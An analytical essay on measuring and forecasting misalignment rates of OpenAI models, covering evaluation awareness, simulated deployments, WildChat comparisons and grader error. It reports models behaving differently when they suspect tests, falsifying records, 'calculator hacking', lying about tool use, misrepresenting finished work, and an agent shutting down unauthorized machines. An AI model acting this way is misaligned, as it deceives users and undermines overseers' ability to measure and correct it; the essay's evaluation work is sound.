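Near-perfect detection doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested while it worked, because only the detector was asked a direct question. In one of the scheming tests, which involves questions about literature, the detector identified 99.66% of the transcripts, but the monitors found no verbalized awareness or metagaming in any of them.

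The 26.80% rate for scheming tests is also not typical of them, because it comes mostly from one of the 15 tests pooled, which OpenAI calls "Sabotage safety eval". That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model mentioned being evaluated in 43.68% of those 6,000. Across the other 14 tests, the rate works out to about 1.8%, and in eight of them it was zero. An evaluator should therefore measure awareness separately for each test instead of applying one figure to all of them.

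### Why a perfect classifier doesn't solve the problem

Suppose a model falsifies a record in 10% of runs when it isn't thinking about oversight and in 2% when it is. If it thinks about oversight in 62% of test runs, a perfect classifier will find falsification in 0.62 × 2% + 0.38 × 10% = 5.0% of them. In production, where it thinks about oversight in 0.12% of conversations, the same classifier will find falsification in about 10%. Both rates are correct, but the test rate is only about half the production rate.

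Test rates can also be too high. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. Metagaming also doesn't guarantee good behavior in a test. On several of OpenAI's alignment tests, an early version of o3 reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved at least as often as before. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every test rate is too low and adjust it upward.

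Some evidence suggests that this reasoning affects what models do. Williams and colleagues had monitors judge how strongly metagaming influenced each decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in production. These scores are a language model's interpretations of the chain of thought, so they don't prove cause and effect. OpenAI also cites an experiment in which o3's statements that it was in a test causally affected how often it misbehaved.

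Even when two models take the same test, the comparison can be distorted if one is more aware of being tested than the other. During one stage of o3's training, the rate at which it verbalized this awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI wasn't training it on such tests. After separate training against scheming, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models' growing ability to recognize tests may have distorted these results.

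Apollo Research's tests of Astra raise the same difficulty. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra verbalized awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that setting, and in 50.6% at its highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned.

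One remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this for its simulation of Astra as a coding agent, removing every task on which either Astra or Sol showed signs of knowing it was being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference on all tasks. That is reassuring, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. On a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before the later stages of training to 2.7% at release, while its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether o3 had become better aligned or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

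Discarding runs in which the model suspects a test also changes the mix of situations. If a model is more likely to suspect a test when the task tempts it to cheat, a smaller share of the remaining runs will contain that temptation.

Resampling real conversations avoids most of the signs that reveal a test. In the GPT-5.2 comparison, resampled and real production traffic had similar detection rates, and their rates on the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6. Coding agents are harder to test this way because another model has to simulate their tools. In the Astra simulation, awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original trajectories. The originals came from several models, so the simulation, the newer models or both could explain the increase.

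### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't resample OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer, and applied their graders. They then compared the rates with those models' production rates.

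This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the conversations, since the models and graders stay the same. The researchers measured error as a factor, so a forecast that is twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. If a behavior's real rate is 20 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 8 or 49 per 100,000, and an error of 1.75 means about 11 or 35.

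Some of the error is chance, because the rarest behaviors produce only a few flags in 100,000 answers. The WildChat forecasts were still somewhat useful, since they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer would want higher accuracy before a release, but an outside auditor may have no other forecasts to use.

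*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a blog post by two of the researchers, gives a fuller account and adds o3 and GPT-5 to the comparison. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was no more than about elevenfold. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models in each category by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so rates from the old conversations reflect real differences between models. GPT-5.1 also used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, at about the same rate on WildChat as in production.

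The forecasts were much worse for behavior that depends on tools or long tasks. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. If a model misreports tool results in 1% of the turns that involve a tool, and such turns make up 20% of production but 2% of the public conversations, its overall rate will be 0.2% in production and 0.02% on the public data, even though the model and the grader behave identically in both.

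Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, as for the rest. The same post gives an average error factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Six of those eight are the agent-related ones, and an error factor can't be less than 1, so a simple average would be at least 28. The researchers must have averaged the errors in different ways. The 37 probably reflects a few very large misses, and it isn't a reliable guide to the typical error for an agent-related category.

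### Grading without the chain of thought

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought, so Williams and colleagues graded the same WildChat answers again without it. The average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The conversations and answers stayed the same, so only the grader's ability to recognize misbehavior changed.

In the blog post, the corresponding figures are 3.6 and 4.0. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models, since the paper's averages cover only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The paper also counts verbalized awareness of being evaluated as a misalignment category, while the post leaves it out. Anyone comparing a new method with these results should therefore use the same models and categories.

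Without the chain of thought, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, a larger increase than the average across categories. This makes sense because an answer that sounds confident gives little sign of the doubts expressed in the reasoning. An auditor who can't see the reasoning could still report rates for most categories but should treat concealed uncertainty separately.

### Ranking models from different companies

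Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 of the prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. The companies have different rules about what their models may write, so the researchers gave the judge no list of categories and left it to decide what counted as misaligned.

The researchers compared their ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, though the researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri chart from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

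This agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary, often trivial questions and the other uses elaborate traps. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects a model's behavior when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common failures such as invented facts, poor judgment about refusals and excessive compliance may account for much of Petri's overall score. If so, we could learn little from the agreement about rare and dangerous behavior, because neither ranking would measure it well.

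Release dates may also account for part of the agreement. Newer models tended to score better under both methods, and any two measures that improve over time will rank old models near the bottom and new ones near the top. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

Sheahan and Carroll also worry that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, which share its policies and safety training. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, replacing a GPT-5.5 judge with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 changed which of those two models scored best. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs reversed, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference. The close match with Petri is better evidence that favoritism didn't reorder the 11 shared models, although favoritism could still have lowered the misalignment rates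 of OpenAI's models without changing their ranks. The researchers could check for this by having judges from the other three companies grade the same 150,000 answers.

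## A test with frozen graders before and after release

A developer can test whether a shared classifier makes evaluation and production rates comparable by forecasting a new model's production rates before release, then measuring them afterward with the same graders. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and their June 2026 study is the closest real test of the practice so far. It is a favorable case because the forecasts come from resampled production conversations, which avoids most of the differences between artificial tests and ordinary use. If the rates had disagreed badly here, there would be no reason to expect agreement between production traffic and a suite of constructed tasks.

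Three of the researchers (Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll) published a forerunner of the method in December 2025, in a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog about evaluating models on production conversations. The post reported two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1 Thinking, asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI writes that this earlier research could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply. OpenAI then piloted the method on GPT-5.4, mainly to check for regressions. It would have investigated further if the method had predicted a large rise in a serious category.

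### From stored conversations to a checked forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user turns at random from conversations with the deployed model, and cut each conversation off after the chosen turn.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the new answers to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
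4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader prompt for each kind, and use the share of answers it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compare the rates.

Freezing the graders prevents anyone from editing a rubric after seeing the production data. Such an edit could bring the two rates together without improving the forecast. Besides comparing rates, the researchers check whether their list missed any important kind of misbehavior.

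The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how users adapt to a new model over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The researchers used about 200,000 conversations from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. With four successive models, there were three launches to forecast, and 20 categories per launch made 60 forecasts. Only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind to the outcome, because the production data for the other 40 were already available when the researchers ran the simulation.

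### What the researchers registered and what they changed

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and statistical tests before they see the results, so that they can't choose the most flattering test afterwards. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation forecasts production rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 will repeat GPT-5.2's rates.
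- It forecasts them better than OpenAI's test of difficult prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in ChatGPT traffic above a rate of about 0.003%.

The researchers filed the first version on March 6, 2026. They describe it as prior to release, although the system card is dated March 5. This hardly matters, because the production sample covers March 12 to 26. On April 20, they replaced the forecasts with new ones from a more realistic simulation but kept the hypotheses, categories and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until April 21, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but six weeks after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the amendment.

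After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. An error in the calculation had made the difficult-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a poor forecast. Both mistakes favored the simulation, so correcting them weakened its results.

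| Version | Better than the previous model's rates | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

To score a forecast, the researchers calculated how surprising the production count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* flags among *N* turns, the score is

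−[*K*·log *p* + (*N* − *K*)·log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

and a lower score is better. They subtracted one method's score from the other's in each category and averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible sign combinations that give an average at least as favorable to the simulation. With nine categories there are 512 combinations, and 24 of them do, which gives 0.047.

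That value is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. They found no support for the primary hypothesis that the simulation beats the previous model's rates.

The scoring rule gives most of the weight to common behaviors, so a few categories decide both tests. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts at a rate of 322.3 per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast 127.2, while GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 was much closer. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. The simulation did best at forecasting lies about tools, predicting a rate of 198.2 when the actual rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8. On extremism, it forecast 1.3 when the actual rate was 4.6, but an error in such a rare category hardly affects the total.

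The difficult-prompt forecasts were also a fairly weak baseline. The test measures failure rates on hard cases, so the researchers had to convert them into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the results of the three earlier models, which are very few points for estimating a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, for instance, and the line converted that result into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4. Non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism together account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage in the second test.

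### Direction and level

Among the nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the most quoted result, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

Only four of those 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from the retrospective analyses. The simulation predicted the direction of all four GPT-5.4 changes correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed were in the extremism category, where every model had a 0% failure rate, so the test could only predict a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Among the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts got 9 directions right and the simulation got 8.

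Restricting the comparison to large changes makes sense because developers care most about those, but nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. The restriction also biases the comparison against the previous model's rates, since each is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 when the real change is that large. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9.

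A developer starts with a forecast of a large change and has to decide whether to believe it. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and in the opposite direction for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the 60 forecast rates and the production rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

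A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in 246.8 of every 100,000 turns and showed awareness of being evaluated in 2.2. Any forecast that puts the common behaviors above the rare ones will correlate well with production. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The result for lying about tools shows that the simulation contains information the old rates lack, but the correlation is poor evidence of this.

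The third hypothesis held. An audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The exact threshold, 0.00286% or about one turn in 35,000, follows from the size of the sample. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 turns, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of behavior, so the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

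This calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behavior that occurs at least ten times. That is a strong assumption, because the audit has to search 700,000 answers for behaviors nobody has defined. If it needed 100 examples to detect a behavior, the threshold would be at least five times as high.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI knows of only one new behavior from these deployments, and it appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking. In GPT-5.1, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study.

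GPT-5.1 was already in use before OpenAI described calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser. Williams and colleagues later simulated the model's deployment by having GPT-5.1 write new answers in stored GPT-5 conversations, so those conversations didn't need to contain the behavior already. Their audit of the simulation found calculator hacking, so the same audit would have found it before release. A fixed suite of tests would have missed it unless someone had thought to look for browser misuse.

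This result is encouraging, but the researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it involves a single, relatively common behavior. It doesn't show that the audit would detect something that occurs ten times in 700,000 turns.

The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behavior. GPT-5.2 had done it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall 85% to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but in production it more than tripled to 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 turns, that is about 246 cases rather than the 12 that the forecast implied.

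The frozen grader is useful even though the forecast failed. The same prompt and judge model labeled both sets of answers, so a changed definition can't explain the 21-fold gap. The researchers could therefore look for the cause in the simulation itself.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains no calculator hacking. OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then, so the old error may be gone. But the earlier simulation also showed very little calculator hacking, and only a check of Sol's production traffic could show whether the new result is accurate.

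### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model really works. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own production conversations. Three rates are then available for each category:

- *A*, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, which is the forecast.
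- *B*, from GPT-5.4 answering its own conversations in the simulation.
- *C*, from GPT-5.4's real production answers.

The model and the conversations are the same for *B* and *C*, so a difference between them comes from the simulated environment, apart from chance. The model and the environment are the same for *A* and *B*, so a difference there comes from the conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

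*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

The errors can partly cancel. If old conversations double a forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the production system, which they have since fixed. They don't explain the mechanism for calculator hacking, but it involves misusing a browser, so it would naturally be sensitive to how the simulation provides one.

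The researchers take this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year. But the result comes from a single launch, and GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 within a few months. If a new product changed how people use ChatGPT, changes in the conversations could become a larger source of error than the simulation.

If the environment shifts every model's rate by the same factor, a developer can cancel the shift by simulating the old model as well. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the production rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the production rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, however, this adjustment would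 have helped about as often as it hurt, so the shift evidently varies from one model to the next.

### Simulating coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things outside the conversation. If an old agent deleted a file, the new one needs an environment where the file still exists. Giving an unreleased model real access would risk the damage the developer wants to forecast.

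Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. The model that played the tools could draw on four things:

- The original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result and a service that failed then fails again.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that need no network.
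- A database of past tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Network services and connected applications that it could read but not change.

To measure realism, the researchers had a judge based on GPT-5.4 pick the real final turn from each pair. Without the additional resources, the judge picked the simulated turn in 11.6% of pairs. With all four resources, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the simulated turns were indistinguishable from real ones. The researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulation's instructions and the judge's, so the result isn't simply due to a weak judge.

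A simulation can fool a judge without reproducing the real rate of misbehavior. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. A simulation in which tools failed slightly less often than in reality could look convincing in nearly every pair and still miss the situations that matter most. The original session is also less useful when the new agent departs from the old one's path, and new kinds of misbehavior are especially likely to begin with such a departure.

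A more direct check is to simulate GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and compare the simulated and real rates of misbehavior. OpenAI reports that the differences were "just about" within the margins of error. This shows that the simulation works for a model whose sessions it can copy from. Validating the forecast for GPT-5.5 would still require that model's real sessions.

That forecast appeared in the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the misbehavior was mild, and the rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both. If OpenAI used about 120,000 sessions for the card too, 0.01% is about 12 flags per model, so the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two.

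OpenAI learned more from reading the flagged sessions than from the totals. It grouped the sessions by what the user was doing and what the agent did wrong, and after human review the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and started making changes when the user had only asked a question. A developer can act on findings like these even if the overall rate is uncertain.

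The simulation predicted more severity 3 behavior for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. In one real session, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking and shut down the processes running on them. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is the nearest thing to a confirmed forecast for coding agents, but OpenAI gives no monitoring rates, so outsiders can't tell how close the forecast was. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, also mistook the simulated turn for the real one in only 42% of pairs.

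### Forecasts in later system cards

The GPT-5.6 card appeared three weeks after the study and contains OpenAI's fullest use of the method on ChatGPT traffic since then. OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the two simulated rates. It singled out four changes as statistically significant:

| Behavior | Predicted change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
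|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Disallowed mental health responses | Down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% |
| Concealed uncertainty | Down 10% |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Down about 30% |

OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two would reach significance by chance even if nothing had changed. One or two of these four predictions could therefore be noise.

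The forecast for sexual content also conflicts with the results on OpenAI's difficult prompts, where the two models scored almost the same (0.948 for Sol and 0.944 for GPT-5.5). Production data could resolve this kind of disagreement, but the card came out at release and could not include such data.

OpenAI did report how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Most of the differences for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several for misaligned behavior were not. Publishing these errors beside a forecast helps readers judge how much to trust the forecast. The GPT-5.4 pilot had no comparable figures.

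The card also shows how easily a developer can lose the final step. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but then changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of them infeasible. It promises to prioritize such checks in future cards. The harassment rates suggest how large the change was. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, it estimated 8.6 for Sol and found no significant difference between Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate must therefore have dropped to a small fraction of the April estimate, and the model's behavior is an unlikely reason. OpenAI could have checked the forecasts if it had kept a copy of the April procedure and run it once on production traffic.

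Later cards have relied less on the method for ChatGPT. The August update to the GPT-5.6 card lists only the difficult prompts under disallowed content for general users. The safe responses section of the September GPT-6 Astra card also consists of difficult prompts and other purpose-built tests. OpenAI did simulate Astra as a coding agent on more than 54,000 internal tasks, so it seems to have kept using the method mainly for agents.

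### When the graders make the same mistakes twice

The same graders label the simulated and production answers, so a mistake they make on one set will probably recur on the other. The two rates can then agree even though both are wrong, and better simulation wouldn't fix this.

Let *s* be a grader's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, equal in both settings. If the true rate is *p*₁ in the simulation and *p*₂ in production, the flagged rates differ by

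(*s* − *f*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

A worse grader has a smaller *s* − *f*, which brings the two flagged rates closer together. If a grader flagged answers at random, *s* would equal *f*, and its forecasts would look perfect except for random variation.

Less extreme grader errors can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.01% of simulated answers and 0.05% of production answers, so the simulation is wrong by a factor of five. A grader with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag 0.109% of the simulated answers and 0.145% of the production answers. The forecast will seem to be wrong by a factor of only 1.3, because most of the flags in both sets are false alarms.

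The results rule out the worst version of this objection, that the graders produce only false alarms at a constant rate. Such graders would have flagged every model equally often, but the flagged rate for lying about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, as the simulation predicted. The grader must be responding to something in the answers that differs between the models and appears in both settings.

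The graders may be flagging something other than lying. If GPT-5.4 used tools more often and the grader misread a fixed share of honest tool reports, flags would rise in both the simulation and production. The study therefore validates forecasts of how often the graders will flag a model's answers, but it doesn't address whether the model misbehaves that often.

Williams and colleagues write that their "reported rates refer to outputs of these fixed measurement procedures", which they describe as validated but possibly imperfect. They say they reused graders OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and cite the GPT-5 card of August 2025.

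This answer is somewhat persuasive, since it means the researchers didn't write new graders to suit their forecasts. But OpenAI has published little validation of the graders, though it may have done more. The GPT-5 card gives precision and recall for one deception monitor but not for each of the 20 categories. Calculator hacking didn't appear until GPT-5.1, about three months after that card, so any validation of the grader for it must have come later.

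The grader for fabricated facts may be especially unreliable. OpenAI suspects that de-identification causes false flags, and the GPT-5.6 card also reports that the judge for this category is known to have lower precision. If the study's grader did too, the category that decided the primary test was also one of the least reliable.

Having people label a sample of the flagged answers would address much of the objection with modest effort. The published rates imply about 10,000 flags in GPT-5.4's production sample, many of them for the same few common behaviors. For each category, people could read 100 flagged answers from simulation and 100 from production, or all of them where there are fewer, for a total of at most 4,000. That would measure the precision of most graders to within about ten percentage points and show whether it differed between simulation and production.

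Reading the flagged transcripts wouldn't reveal what the graders missed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its chain of thought. If GPT-5.4 had misled users in a way that left no trace in its chain of thought or its answers, the graders would have found no cases before or after release, and the forecast would have counted as a success.
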